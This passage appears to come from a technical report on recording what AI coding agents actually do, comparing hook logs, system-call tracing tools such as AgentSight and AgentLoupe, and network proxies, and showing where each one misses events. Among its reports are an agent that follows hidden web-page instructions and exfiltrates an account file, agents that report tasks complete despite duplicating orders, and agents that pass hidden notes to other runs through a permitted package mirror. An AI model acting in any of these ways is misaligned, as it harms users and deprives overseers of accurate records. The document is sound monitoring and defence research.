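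Elastic found that file reads, which file comparison misses, outnumbered shell commands by about four to one. The company detects reads of credentials by searching for file names such as those ending in `.env` or `.pem`. Its first pattern for the word "credentials" also matched ordinary project files, so Elastic tightened the rule. The search checks the file-path field, which is empty in the sample entry for a shell command. In the constructed session, the search would find a read of the credentials file if the agent used Cursor's file-reading tool, but finding a read by a shell command would need a separate rule for the command's text.

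Elastic says it records command lines, file paths and tool names but, for privacy, not file contents, prompts or the model's replies. An inventory built from such a record of the constructed session should mark the email's text as withheld.

The deployment could also fail to record actions without any warning. Cursor reads its hook settings only when it starts, so Elastic's deployment system reported success on machines that weren't yet recording anything. Cursor also failed to run the script if its path contained a space, and gave no error. The script approves each action before writing the log entry, so that a logging fault can't hold up a developer. A missing entry is therefore not proof that the agent did nothing. Elastic looks for machines that remain active but stop sending events, which can reveal a broken collector but not the loss of an individual entry.

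### Prempti

Prempti applies fixed rules to each tool call before it runs. The team behind Falco, an open-source security monitor, introduced it in May 2026 as an experimental project that at first supported only Claude Code. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Falco, a hook sends each call to Falco's rule engine, which allows it, blocks it or asks the user. In monitor mode, Prempti only logs the results. The default rules include checks for files outside the project directory and files that often contain credentials, so Prempti could have flagged the tool call that read credentials in the constructed session.

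Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents* promises an audit trail for every shell command, file read or write, web fetch and call to an external tool server. The trail covers these tool calls, but not everything they cause. Falco's *Introducing Prempti* acknowledges that Prempti intercepts "tool calls as declared by the agent". If an agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti records the compile command and the command `./main`, but not what the program does.

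Rules that search a command's text can also produce false alarms. One of Prempti's rules blocks any shell command that contains `| bash`, because attackers often download a script and pass it straight to the shell. The same characters in a git commit message would trigger the rule, although git would only store them as text.

### Why the text of a command doesn't determine its effect

Commands that look harmless have the same problem as Falco's compiled program. Suppose the agent in the constructed session changed the test database by running `make migrate`. The project's Makefile determines what this does, as in Wu and colleagues' example of a clean-up command. One Makefile might apply changes to the existing test database. Another might delete the database and rebuild it with sample data. A third might take the database's address from an environment variable, which could point to a database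 the whole team shares. The tool call is identical in all three cases, and each run can end with exit status 0.

A command's effect is E = g(c, s), where c is the command's text and s is the state of the computer and any services it contacts. If g(c, s₁) and g(c, s₂) differ, any rule that predicts the effect from c alone, however well it parses commands, will give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in at least one.

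Saving the Makefile with the log would add part of s, but often not enough. The Makefile may start a script that loads a set of migration files, and the migration tool usually checks the database to see which ones it has already applied. If the agent runs `make migrate` twice, the second run may change nothing, even though the command and the project's code are the same.

By default, `make` prints each command from the Makefile before running it, so the output in the log might show that the second Makefile deleted the database. But a Makefile can turn this printing off, and `make` doesn't print the commands inside any scripts it starts. An inventory based on the log alone should therefore record "ran `make migrate`, exit status 0", not "migrated the test database". Describing the effect requires another source, such as a comparison of the database before and after the command, or a trace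 of the command as it runs.

The table applies this to the whole session, assuming the agent used the harness's own tools for reading and editing files and for email, and shell commands for everything else. "Readable" means the text of the call determines the effect, provided the call succeeded.

| Effect | From the text of the call | What the result may add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Five source files edited | Readable, apart from small differences in the old text | The exact diff |
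| 2. Ignored settings file written | Readable, including the contents | Confirmation |
| 3. Credentials read | Readable | The credentials themselves |
| 4. Temporary script created, run and deleted | Readable, but anything the script did is often a guess | Exit status and printed output |
| 5. Test database changed | A guess | Exit status, perhaps a list of migrations |
| 6. Package downloaded | A guess, since the tool may choose the version or use a saved copy | Often the packages installed |
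| 7. Branch pushed | A guess, since the destination may depend on git's settings | Usually the destination and branch |
| 8. Remote build and preview site | Absent | Usually nothing |
| 9. Order created with the supplier | A guess, since the supplier's system decides what to create | The supplier's reply, perhaps with an order number |
| 10. Email accepting the annual plan | Readable, including the wording | Confirmation that the mail service accepted it |

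The push shows why an inventory should use results where possible. Developers often type only `git push`, and longer commands usually identify the remote repository by a short name such as `origin`. Git looks up the address in its settings and normally prints it when the push succeeds. An inventory that copied only the command would omit the address, which a reader needs to notice a push to the wrong repository.

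The credentials create the opposite problem: if the harness logs the result of every read, it copies the secret into the log, where anyone with access can read it. The inventory needs only the path, so the program that writes it should leave out the contents.

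## Tracing system calls

A trace of system calls records the requests made to the kernel, the core of the operating system, by `make migrate` and every program it starts. It can show what the command did, which the log of tool calls often can't, and it includes file reads, which file comparison misses. However, a single command can produce thousands of events, and a collector that falls behind may lose some of them.

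### Why local effects pass through the kernel

A program can calculate and change its own memory without help, but the processor prevents it from operating the disk or the network card directly. To open a file, start another program or make a connection, it has to make a system call. The kernel then checks permissions, performs the operation and returns a result. Compiled programs need system calls just as shell commands do, so a trace also covers programs that Prempti records only as `./main`.

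Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, reduce a program's interactions with the kernel to six operations: creating a process, replacing the program a process runs, ending a process, and reading, writing and renaming files. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, count 407 system calls in Linux 6.14. There are more calls than operations partly because several calls do the same job, so a rule that looks only for `open` would miss files that programs open with `openat`, `openat2` or `creat`.

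### The migration command, call by call

Suppose the test database in the constructed session is an SQLite file and the Makefile runs a Python script. The invented trace below leaves out hundreds of routine calls and some arguments. Its format follows *strace(1)*, the manual for the Linux tracing program strace, with line numbers added. The second number on each line identifies the process.

```
 1  4100  execve("/usr/bin/make", ["make", "migrate"], ...) = 0
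 2  4100  openat(AT_FDCWD, "Makefile", O_RDONLY) = 3
 3  4100  clone(...) = 4101
 4  4101  execve("/usr/bin/python3", ["python3", "migrate.py"], ...) = 0
 5  4101  openat(AT_FDCWD, "local.ini", O_RDONLY) = -1 ENOENT
 6  4101  openat(AT_FDCWD, "migrations/0007.sql", O_RDONLY) = 3
 7  4101  openat(AT_FDCWD, "test.db", O_RDWR|O_CREAT, 0644) = 4
 8  4101  pwrite64(4, "SQLite format 3\0"..., 4096, 0) = 4096
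 9  4101  pwrite64(4, ..., 4096, 8192) = 4096
10  4101  exit_group(0) = ?
```

Each line contains the name of the call, its arguments in parentheses and, after the equals sign, its result. In lines 1 to 4, process 4100 runs `make`, reads the Makefile and creates process 4101, which runs Python. Line 5 is a failed attempt to open a file that doesn't exist. In line 7, the script opens the database for reading and writing, and the kernel returns 4, the number this process will use for the open file. The calls in lines 8 and 9 each write 4,096 bytes, at different positions in the file.

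An inventory could condense this to "`make migrate` ran `migrate.py`, which read `migrations/0007.sql` and wrote 8,192 bytes to `test.db`". The trace would have included a call to delete `test.db` if the Makefile had rebuilt the database, or a connection to another machine if it had used the team's shared database.

Lines 8 and 9 don't contain the file's name. Unless the collector adds it, the inventory program has to record from line 7 that 4 means `test.db` in process 4101, and delete that record when the process closes the file, because the kernel reuses these numbers. If line 7 is missing, the program can report that the script wrote 8,192 bytes, but not to which file.

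### Attributing events by process tree

Line 3 connects the Python script to `make`. Similar events connect `make` to the shell that the harness started, and the shell to the harness. The inventory program can use these links to decide which events belong to the session. It starts with a set containing only the harness's process. When a process in the set creates another, the program adds the new one. It removes each process that ends, because Linux also reuses process numbers. An event belongs to the session if its process is in the set when the event occurs.

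Tracing the process tree solves two problems that file comparison doesn't. The inventory leaves out the developer's typo fix because the harness didn't start the editor that made it. And if the harness starts a new process for each command, each command has its own branch of the tree, so when a development server started by the agent's twelfth command writes a file during the fifteenth, the write can be traced to the twelfth.

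The collector has to record the link between each process and its parent when the process starts. If a parent ends before its child, Linux assigns the child a new parent, and the list of running processes no longer shows the original one. For processes in a container, the collector can instead use the control group, a set of processes that the kernel manages together. Container software normally gives each container its own control group, so events from that group belong to the container regardless of which process started which.

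A trace of the harness's process tree misses work that the agent's programs request from a process already running outside the tree. Suppose the test database ran on a PostgreSQL server that the developer had started that morning. The migration script would send the server a request, and the server would write the files. The trace would contain the request but none of the writes.

### strace, Linux audit and eBPF

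strace stops the traced process at the start of each system call, reads the arguments, lets the kernel do the work, and stops the process again to read the result. With the option `-f` it also follows child processes. All this stopping makes it slow, and Houssel and colleagues rate the method poor for efficiency. They add that it may be the only one available where the user has no control over the host, as in serverless containers. strace is convenient for examining a single command, but it prints the first 32 bytes of each string by default. In the constructed session, a trace of the agent reading the credentials file could contain the start of a password.

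The Linux audit system is part of the kernel and follows rules that administrators set about which calls to record. According to *Ellipsis* (2022), a study of auditing on real-time systems, the kernel compares each call with the rules, queues a record of any match and lets the program continue. A separate program later writes the queue to disk. Grubb (2006) warns in *audit_set_backlog_limit(3)* that bursts of activity can overrun the queue, which holds 64 records by default. The kernel's response to a full queue depends on a setting. The kernel also counts the records it discards, as Debian's *auditctl.8* describes. An inventory based on Linux audit should print how much this count rose during the session, since any increase means the record is incomplete.

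The newest of the three, eBPF, lets an administrator load small programs into a running kernel. Before accepting a program, the kernel checks that it will finish and access only permitted memory. The administrator attaches the program to a point in the kernel, such as the start of `openat`. Each time any process reaches that point, the eBPF program runs and can write a record to a buffer for an ordinary program to collect.

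Houssel and colleagues measured the overhead on a 24-core machine by generating 50,000 connections, files or processes. Programs attached to the start of system calls added 0.8 to 1.7% to processor time for connections, 1.2 to 1.3% for processes and 8.1 to 9.1% for files. But a call may fail after it starts, as the one on line 5 of the trace does, so an inventory also needs each call's result to avoid listing failed attempts as effects. Getting the result generally means attaching a second program to the end of the call, which roughly doubles the work per event.

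The researchers recommend attaching the tracing program to the points where the kernel makes its security checks. If it runs last there, it records only operations that the other checks have allowed. At the start of a call, file names and many other arguments are still in the traced program's memory. If that memory changes after the arguments are recorded but before the kernel reads them, the record can differ from the real operation. Recording at the security checks avoids this problem because they happen after the kernel has made its own copy.

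### Events without a purpose

None of these collectors records why an agent did something. The migration trace contains two writes to a file, but it doesn't show that they added a column for annual plans or that the developer had asked for a library upgrade. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the semantic gap. In its example, an agent asked to reorganize code reads a malicious instruction on a web page and inserts a backdoor. The log of tool calls shows that a script ran successfully, and the system trace shows that a shell wrote to a file, but either record could also come from legitimate work.

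An inventory can leave out the purpose of events, but it is much easier to read if it lists each group of events under the model's request that led to it. AgentSight is designed to make that connection.

### AgentSight

AgentSight records an agent's exchanges with its model alongside its system calls, without changing the agent. The exchanges are encrypted in transit, so intercepted network traffic would be unreadable. AgentSight therefore attaches eBPF programs to the functions that the agent's encryption library uses to send and receive data. It copies outgoing text just before encryption and incoming text just after decryption, then reassembles replies that arrive in fragments.

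Other eBPF programs record the start of processes and selected system calls, such as those that open files and make connections. AgentSight builds the agent's process tree inside the kernel and discards events from other processes there, which keeps the volume down. Then it links events to the model's replies using three signals:

- **Process tree.** The event comes from the agent or one of its descendants.
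- **Time.** The event follows a reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments.** A file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in a system call.

In the constructed session, the model's reply would contain `make migrate`. If a descendant of the harness started `make` with the argument `migrate` a moment later, AgentSight could link the command to the reply by all three signals. The writes to `test.db` might come several seconds later and contain no text from the reply, but the process tree would still connect them to `make`.

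These links are deterministic because they follow fixed rules, but they can be wrong. Two commands that run at once may open the same file, and a slow machine may delay an event past the time window. Zheng and colleagues say the three signals "definitively establish causal relationships", but they report no test of how often the links are correct.

AgentSight's final step isn't deterministic because it gives the linked trace to a second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst, and presents that model's explanation and confidence score as the result. Anyone who wants a deterministic inventory has to stop before this step and use the linked events directly.

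In one of three case studies, the researchers asked an agent to download and build a C project whose README file led to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent the machine's file listing its user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events, from fetching the page to sending the file, and its rules merged them into 37. The second model judged that the agent's actions didn't fit its task and gave a high score for an attack. Without that judgement, a person could still read the 37 events and see the file and the connection, but would have to notice unaided that they didn't fit the task.

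In another, an agent running on GPT-4o mini kept calling a web search tool with the same wrong arguments. AgentSight detected unusual resource use, and the second model identified the repeated error. A fixed rule that counts identical failed calls could also have found this loop. The remaining study followed six Claude Code agents working on one software project. It produced 3,153 events after merging, and the analysis showed agents waiting for each other and retrying because of locked files. Each of the three studies demonstrates AgentSight on a single example, so they don't show how often it would miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

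To measure the slowdown, Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code on three tasks, each three times with AgentSight and three times without. The tasks took 2.9% longer on average with AgentSight. With so few runs, ordinary variation in the model's response time could account for much of the difference. The largest slowdown, 4.9% on the writing task, was only 1.1 seconds.

According to eunomia-bpf's current *AgentSight* documentation, recording with eBPF requires Linux and administrator rights, though the agent itself can run as an ordinary user. AgentSight can't follow Cursor this way, so it reads Cursor's own session files instead. Its reports can also use session files from Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI when there is no eBPF recording. Such a report may look similar to one based on eBPF, but it depends on what the agent's own software logged, so an inventory should name the source of each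 line. The documentation also advises users to treat recordings as sensitive, since they can contain prompts, replies and file paths.

### AgentLoupe's labels

AgentSight can lose the connection between an agent and an effect that happens much later or outside the agent's process tree. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a script and schedules it to run every hour. The system's scheduler, which the agent didn't start, runs the script long after the agent has finished, so neither the process tree nor a half-second time window links the run to the agent.

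AgentLoupe therefore attaches a label to files and connections as well as processes. Like AgentSight, it reads the agent's exchanges with the model at the encryption library. When it detects a new, independent prompt, it assigns a number to the process thread that sent the prompt, and the number then spreads by fixed rules:

1. A new process inherits the label of its parent.
2. A file that a labelled process writes gets the process's label.
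3. A process that opens or runs a labelled file gets the file's label.
4. A label also passes through a network connection, from the sending process to the receiving one.

AgentLoupe stores the labels in kernel tables and includes the label in every record, so software can later group the records without guessing from times or matching text. In the example, the script and the schedule carry the agent's label. The scheduler opens them an hour later, and the connection the script makes gets the same label.

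Labels that spread this easily can end up on almost everything. If the developer opens one of the agent's five edited source files in an editor, the third rule gives the editor the agent's label, and the second rule gives that label to every file the developer saves afterwards. AgentLoupe limits the spread by starting a new label at each independent prompt and linking it to the old one instead of merging them. It also blocks older labels from replacing newer ones and labels from passing directly between sessions, but it records each blocked transfer as a link. Users can also exclude paths and set labels to expire.

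Bao and colleagues tested the scheduled script and a second case, in which one session wrote a harmful instruction into a file and a later session read and followed it. AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries in the first case and 126 in the second, and in both it linked the delayed effect to the exchange that caused it. A language model then rated the risk, and that step is no more deterministic than AgentSight's. Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight's design would have made it miss both links, but they leave a side-by-side test of such cases to future work. They also say that nobody has yet measured how often AgentLoupe's labels spread too far or not far enough.

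The researchers timed both tools on tasks similar to those in the AgentSight paper, with five runs each. The table gives the extra time compared with no tracing. The bottom row is the simple average of the three tasks.

| Task | AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe without spreading labels | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
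| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |
| Average | 2.9% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 6.7% |

Differences of a percentage point or two are probably noise. The two averages for AgentSight agree even though the results for individual tasks don't, and one AgentLoupe configuration appears to make compiling faster. Compiling involves few exchanges with the model, so the rise in its overhead from −0.1% to 7.7% is the clearest sign of how much spreading labels slows work down.

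Agent-Warden, the system of Cui and colleagues, also spreads markers between processes and files without using a language model. It marks a process only after the process has read data from a marked file, whereas AgentLoupe does so as soon as the process opens the file. But when a marked process ends, Agent-Warden also marks its parent, which the researchers acknowledge overstates the connection. Agent-Warden slowed their test workloads by 0.2 to 3.5%. It doesn't record exchanges with the model, so it can trace a file back to the agent but not to a specific request.

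### Events lost under load

A collector in the kernel passes its records through a buffer to an ordinary program that stores them. If records arrive faster than this program can read them, the buffer fills up, and either the traced programs wait or records are lost. *WOOTdroid* (2026), a tracing system for Android, notes that common tracing buffers overwrite their oldest entries without warning. A single missing connection record can break the link between a suspicious download and the address it came from.

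*eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich, 2024) measured these losses using programs that make a known number of system calls. One imitates a mail server's file operations, and another repeatedly starts a small program. In the mail-server test, run on a single thread, the research systems CamFlow and ProvBPF lost about 66% and 98% of the checked events, respectively. The monitoring tool Sysdig captured everything only after the researchers slowed the tests about threefold. Linux audit lost nothing, but it slowed the two tests by factors of about eight and five.

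Linux audit did much worse in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023), which used a script that makes system calls as fast as possible. Linux audit lost nearly all events once the script reached 1% of its top speed, and Sysdig lost over 98% on 32-core machines. Linux audit probably did worse here than in the result of Sekar and colleagues because the load was heavier and the kernel was set to handle a full queue differently. It is therefore hard to judge how complete a collector's record is without knowing the load and the settings.

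eAudit, which Sekar and colleagues built with eBPF, avoids the losses mainly by sending records in batches. Let t_q be the time needed to put one message in the shared buffer and t_s the time needed to wake the program that stores it. If each message holds p events and the storing program wakes once every w messages, the cost per event is

t_q / p + t_s / (w · p).

On the 12-core machine used to test eAudit, t_q was about 0.8 microseconds and t_s about 2.9. Sending every event separately (p = w = 1) takes 3.7 microseconds per event, which limits the storing program to roughly 270,000 events a second. With p = 100 and w = 8, the time per event falls to about 0.01 microseconds. eAudit lost no events in any of the seven tests, including one that made about 17 million calls a second.

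With batching, events still in memory are lost if the machine fails or someone stops the collector. Up to (N + w) · p events can be in memory at once on a machine with N processors, or 2,000 in this configuration. eAudit reduces the risk by sending important events, such as the start of a program, almost immediately. In most of the single-processor tests, it had a few hundred events in memory, compared with thousands or hundreds of thousands for Sysdig.

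Houssel and colleagues later repeated the comparison and again found that eAudit lost no events, while four systems that build a graph of processes and files lost 90 to 100% of events in most tests. eAudit records the raw events and defers building the graph. An inventory program can likewise apply its rules after the session, since they need only the stored records.

In a three-minute run of the mail-server test, Sysdig produced 9 gigabytes of raw records, Linux audit 26 and CamFlow 41. Much of this is wasteful formatting. To record the same information about each call, eAudit uses an average of 17 bytes per event, Sysdig 175 and Linux audit 850.

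Agent sessions are usually much lighter than these tests, because the agent spends a lot of its time waiting for the model. Compiling the Linux kernel is closer to an agent's heavier work. During that compilation, Sysdig lost almost no events, but two other eBPF tools, Tracee and Tetragon, lost a significant share. Event loss is mainly a risk during short bursts of activity. In the constructed session, the package download might unpack thousands of files in a few seconds, and the records lost in that time could include the connection that shows where the package came from. The AgentSight and AgentLoupe papers don't report how many events their tools lost. Users could check their own collector by running a command that creates a known number of files and counting the records.

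### Changes without their own calls

A system call trace can miss individual changes to a file even if the collector drops no events. A program can ask the kernel to map a file into its memory, then change the file by writing to that memory. Some databases work this way. The trace contains the mapping request but not the individual changes, which the kernel writes to disk later. An inventory can record that the process mapped the file with write permission, and use hashes taken before and after to determine whether the file changed.

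Linux programs can also use an interface called io_uring to place many input and output requests in a shared queue, without needing a separate system call for each. Linux audit has a separate list of rules for these operations, according to Ubuntu's copy of its manual, and ordinary system call rules aren't enough to cover them. An inventory should therefore state which interfaces its collector covered.

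### Where the trace ends

A good trace contains most of what a reader would want to know about the first six effects in the constructed session: the files the agent wrote, the credentials it read, the temporary script from creation to deletion, and the processes responsible. It contains much less about the other four. When the agent pushes the branch, the trace shows git connecting to an address and sending bytes that are normally already encrypted. The build runs on another machine's kernel, so it leaves no events in this trace. The order and the email appear only as connections and byte counts.

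## Tracing network traffic

For the push, the order and the email in the constructed session, a basic network record shows where the data went and how much there was, which is little more than the system-call trace shows. A sandbox can also record the contents of requests, though this takes more work and stores secrets. Neither kind of record shows what a service did with a request after receiving it.

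### Connection records and name lookups

A connection record, or flow record, has one line per connection, with the two addresses and ports, the start time, the duration and the number of bytes sent each way. The kernel, a firewall or a router can produce it. These two invented lines could come from the constructed session:

```
start     duration  from            to                 sent    received
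14:02:11  3.8 s     10.0.0.5:51514  203.0.113.20:443   2,310   18,446,201
14:09:40  0.4 s     10.0.0.5:51702  198.51.100.7:443   1,874          912
```

The top line is the package download and the bottom line is the supplier order. A reader could guess the download from the 18 megabytes received, but couldn't identify the order from its line. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) points out that, at the system-call level, installing a package and sending data to an attacker's server are both connections to some address on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic. Byte counts help only with large transfers, because a credentials file can be smaller than the routine headers of a web request. The record also doesn't show how many requests were sent, since a program can send many through one connection.

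The recorded addresses also depend on where the collector is. *SNAS* (2026) describes a network for sandboxes that checks the destination of every packet and then sends the traffic through logging proxies. The proxies replace the sandbox's private address with their own public one, so any collector beyond them records an address that many sandboxes may share. To assign a log line to one session, an inventory program needs the proxies' connection tables.

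A program usually starts with a name such as `api.supplier.example` and asks a name server for its address, so a log of these lookups can link the address 198.51.100.7 to the supplier. The link may be missing if the program reused an earlier answer or encrypted the lookup, and may be ambiguous because many sites can share one address. The opening message of an encrypted connection is often a better source, since it normally includes the server's name in readable form. According to *Connection Escrow* (2026), which describes a system for controlling agents' outgoing connections, a control that doesn't look inside the encryption can use only the destination, the port and this name.

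*ShieldNet* (2026) combines lookups, opening messages and web requests into a single sequence of events, and filters out background traffic such as package-manager updates. The filter may suit its purpose of detecting attacks, but a similar one in an inventory could remove the package download, which is one of the ten effects.

### Recording requests through a proxy

Most web traffic uses an encryption protocol called TLS. The program and the server agree on keys that nobody between them has, so a router can count the bytes but not read them. The program also checks the server's certificate, a file that links the server's name to its public key and is signed by an authority the program trusts.

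An operator who controls the sandbox can add an authority to that trusted list. *WAREX* (2025), a system for testing web agents under network failures, does this with mitmproxy, an open-source proxy. If the agent's order went through such a proxy, the steps would be as follows:

1. The program asks the proxy for a connection to `api.supplier.example`.
2. The proxy presents a certificate for that name, signed by its own authority.
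3. The program accepts the certificate because the sandbox trusts the authority.
4. The proxy decrypts the request, records it and sends it to the supplier over a second encrypted connection.
5. The proxy records the supplier's reply and passes it back.

The record then contains the method (`POST`, which usually submits something), the full address, the body of the order and the reply.

A proxy can record only the traffic that reaches it. Many programs read the proxy's address from an environment variable, but others ignore it, so WAREX also configured the browser separately and tried redirecting the whole system's traffic. Blocking every other route is safer for an inventory. Joos and Pradel allow connections only to the proxy and to programs on the same machine, and the kernel refuses the rest. Because local connections are allowed, the proxy wouldn't record requests to a database server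 running on the agent's machine.

The proxy also has to cover the harness. In a test set-up in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), the agent's container has no outside network access, but the harness sends any web request that a separate guard approves, so a collector inside the container would miss these requests. The table assumes the proxy covers both the harness and the commands it runs. The table leaves out effects that involve only local files, although the model's replies requesting them would also pass through the proxy.

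| Effect | Connection records and lookups | Intercepting proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Credentials read | Bytes sent to the model provider | The credentials, inside the next request to the model |
| 6. Package downloaded | The registry's name and the size | The package's address, usually with its version |
| 7. Branch pushed | The git host's name and the size | The repository and branch, if git used HTTPS |
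| 8. Remote build and preview site | No | No |
| 9. Order created with the supplier | The supplier's name and the size | The full request and reply |
| 10. Email accepting the annual plan | The mail service's name and the size | The text, if the agent used a web-based mail service |

Git can also push over SSH, a different encrypted protocol. The proxy that Joos and Pradel use can forward SSH connections, but this reveals only the destination's name or address and the port.

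### Capture before encryption

A collector can avoid the substitute certificate by copying data inside the program just before encryption, as AgentSight does for an agent's exchanges with its model. Connection Escrow applies this method to outgoing traffic and adds a check for unrecorded data. It holds each encrypted message until the matching readable text arrives from the program's TLS library. If none arrives in time, it blocks the message, so a program whose encryption the collector can't observe loses its connection.

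The program still checks the server's real certificate, and no proxy holds a key to the traffic. However, the collector has to find the right function in every TLS library the agent's programs use, including libraries built into the programs. Connection Escrow copies at most 16 kibibytes of each write, but it records the write's full length, so an inventory program can mark the copy of a longer write as incomplete.

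### Stored secrets, broken clients and volume

Web requests usually carry a credential, such as the key that identifies the company to the supplier. A complete log therefore contains every key the agent used, as well as the text of the email. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) recommends keeping secrets out of logs and traces, and using scanners to find any that get in. If the inventory has to show that two requests used the same key, the program can store a hash of the key instead. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent sessions, used to log the first eight characters of its own access tokens and now logs 12 characters of a hash. Older entries still contain the token prefixes because the recorder doesn't rewrite its chain of records. Hashing works well for long random tokens, but someone could recover a short password by guessing it and comparing the hashes.

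Another option is to keep keys away from the agent. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto et al., 2026) describes SplitBench, a system for grading coding agents. SplitBench sends model requests through a relay that adds the provider's credentials, so a log taken before the relay adds them wouldn't contain the key.

Intercepting proxies also break some programs. Some languages and browsers keep their own lists of trusted certificate authorities, which the operator has to change separately. Other programs accept only one particular certificate and reject the proxy's even if the sandbox trusts it. The operator can exempt these programs from interception, but the inventory then has only connection records for them and should say so. Without an exemption, the agent gets a certificate error and may spend part of the session trying to fix it, which it would not have done without the proxy.

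Most network traffic comes from downloads and calls to the model. Many harnesses resend the whole conversation with each model request. If each of n turns adds k bytes, the requests total k · n(n + 1) / 2 bytes. A session of 60 turns at 10 kilobytes each has 600 kilobytes of conversation but produces about 18 megabytes of requests. To save space, an inventory program can store just the new part of each request and the size and hash of each downloaded file.

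### Four outcomes to keep apart

"Contacted the supplier" could describe a failed connection or a completed order. An inventory needs at least four labels, each with its own evidence.

| Outcome | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Attempted | The program tried to connect or sent a request, and no refusal or answer is on record |
| Blocked | The control that refused the request logged its decision |
| Answered by a simulated service | The configuration identifies the answering program as a stand-in |
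| Answered by the real service | The proxy forwarded the request outside and received the reply from there |

The reply alone is often not enough to tell whether the agent's environment blocked a request or the site itself refused it. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark for agents in restricted environments, a request to a blocked site returns the status code 403, meaning "forbidden". A real supplier returns the same code to a customer without the right permissions. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model, adds a reason to its 403 replies, which makes its blocks easier to identify. It also has an audit mode that logs requests it would have denied but lets them through, so an inventory program that counted those entries as blocked would be wrong.

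A sandbox's settings don't prove that its network access was blocked. *Sandman* (2026) describes a live check of six sandboxes labelled as having no outgoing access. All six reached the internet because only a patched version of one component installed the block. *Permission Denied* guards against this by testing, before the agent starts, that each restriction works and that permitted operations still succeed. An inventory could include the results of such tests with the session's records.

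Simulated answers are the easiest to mistake for real ones because they are designed to imitate them. WAREX's proxy can change traffic, so even a reply from a real website may reach the agent altered.

### A sandbox with no outside network

An operator can disconnect the sandbox from the network entirely and still learn what the agent's programs tried to send. Wu and colleagues do this when they run a proposed command before deciding whether to allow it. Their report labels each network event as observed, attempted only, or answered by a simulated service.

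In one example, a script that supposedly checks a project's dependencies reads a credentials file and then tries to reach each of three destinations 16 times. Every attempt fails because the network is unreachable. The report links the attempts to the script and the credentials file, so a reader can see the danger even though nothing left the machine.

All three destinations are on port 53, which programs normally use for name lookups. The script was probably trying to find a server's address, and without an answer it couldn't contact the server. The report excerpt therefore doesn't show the intended recipient or what the script would have sent. Wu and colleagues suggest a recording proxy that answers with placeholders, so that the program continues far enough to send its request. But an invented answer can affect all later actions. If the agent in the constructed session received a false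 order number from the proxy, it might quote that number in the email to the supplier.

### Two requests, and zero, one or two orders

Even a complete record of requests to the real supplier doesn't show how many orders exist. Suppose the agent submits the order, gets no reply for 30 seconds, then resubmits it and still gets no reply. The proxy has recorded two identical requests.

If an agent receives no reply to an order request and retries it, the supplier may create zero, one or two orders if it treats the requests as separate. Even if the supplier confirms an order in reply to the retry, there may be two orders, because it may have created one from the first request before its reply was lost.

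Many services let the client attach an idempotency key, a unique label that marks a retry as the same request. If both requests carry the same key and the supplier honours it, N is the larger of x₁ and x₂, so it can't exceed 1. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) simulates this with retries that always succeed. A retry with the original key always leaves one effect. A retry with a changed key leaves one effect if the original request never ran, and two if it had finished or was still in progress. The simulated guarantee holds only if the contents are the same and the service still has the key, which it keeps for 24 hours. A proxy log can show that the agent sent matching keys, but not that the supplier honoured them.

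Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how agents handle this uncertainty. Nine models worked with six simulated services in which Li deliberately caused faults, and a program compared the results with a ledger of what the services had done. When a service had acted but its reply was lost, the stronger models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of sessions, because they checked before retrying. When the first request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56% of sessions, because the check found nothing, the agent tried again, and both requests took effect. These rates apply to sessions with injected faults, so they don't show how often duplicates occur in ordinary use. In 90% of the sessions with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a developer relying on its self-report would have missed the duplicate.

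An inventory program that queries the supplier's list of orders at the end of the session can make the same mistake as those agents, because a request still in progress may produce an order after the query. Li proves that no policy based only on checking can both complete the task and rule out a duplicate unless there is a known limit on how long a request can remain in progress. The inventory should therefore print the time of the query and mark the order count as provisional. Reading the supplier's own record of the order later gives better evidence.

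The number of recorded requests can differ from the number the agent made. Some client libraries retry automatically, so the harness may log one tool call while the proxy logs three requests. In Li's tests, adding automatic retries lowered the share of sessions with exactly the required effects from 72% to 50%. The network can also duplicate a request after it passes the proxy. Li simulated a network that delivers one request twice and returns an ordinary success message. The proxy would record one request and one reply, even though the service would hold two orders.

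### Requests accepted for later

Some services reply before they do the work. HTTP status code 202 means a server has accepted a request but hasn't finished processing it, and the processing may later fail. In the constructed session, a mail service might accept the email at once, but delivery might fail an hour later because the supplier's address doesn't exist. The service's reply would therefore support the entry "mail service accepted the message" but not "supplier received the message".

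The remote build is harder to find because, after confirming that it received the branch, the git host contacts the build machine over a connection that never passes through the sandbox. The network record contains only the push unless the host's reply mentions the build, in which case the inventory can include what the reply says.

### Permitted destinations that receive data

Operators often allow connections to package registries and the model provider because the agent can't work without them. This traffic belongs in the inventory even if it looks routine, because both destinations also receive data.

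SplitBench's proxy admits traffic by site name. Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge that allowing a site opens the whole service, because the proxy doesn't see what a connection carries. They cite OpenAI's evaluations, in which agents used a permitted package mirror to leave notes for other runs. Those notes would have looked like package downloads in a list of destinations. Avalon-M1's proxy decrypts requests and can apply rules to the method and path as well as the site. An inventory program can use the same details to separate most downloads from uploads. But even a download request sends text to the registry in its address, so the program should keep the full address, with any secrets removed.

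The model provider usually receives more of the project than any other outside party. In the constructed session, it also receives the credentials, and an inventory that excludes model traffic would omit that disclosure. The inventory should at least list the provider as a recipient and name the sensitive files whose contents the harness sent.

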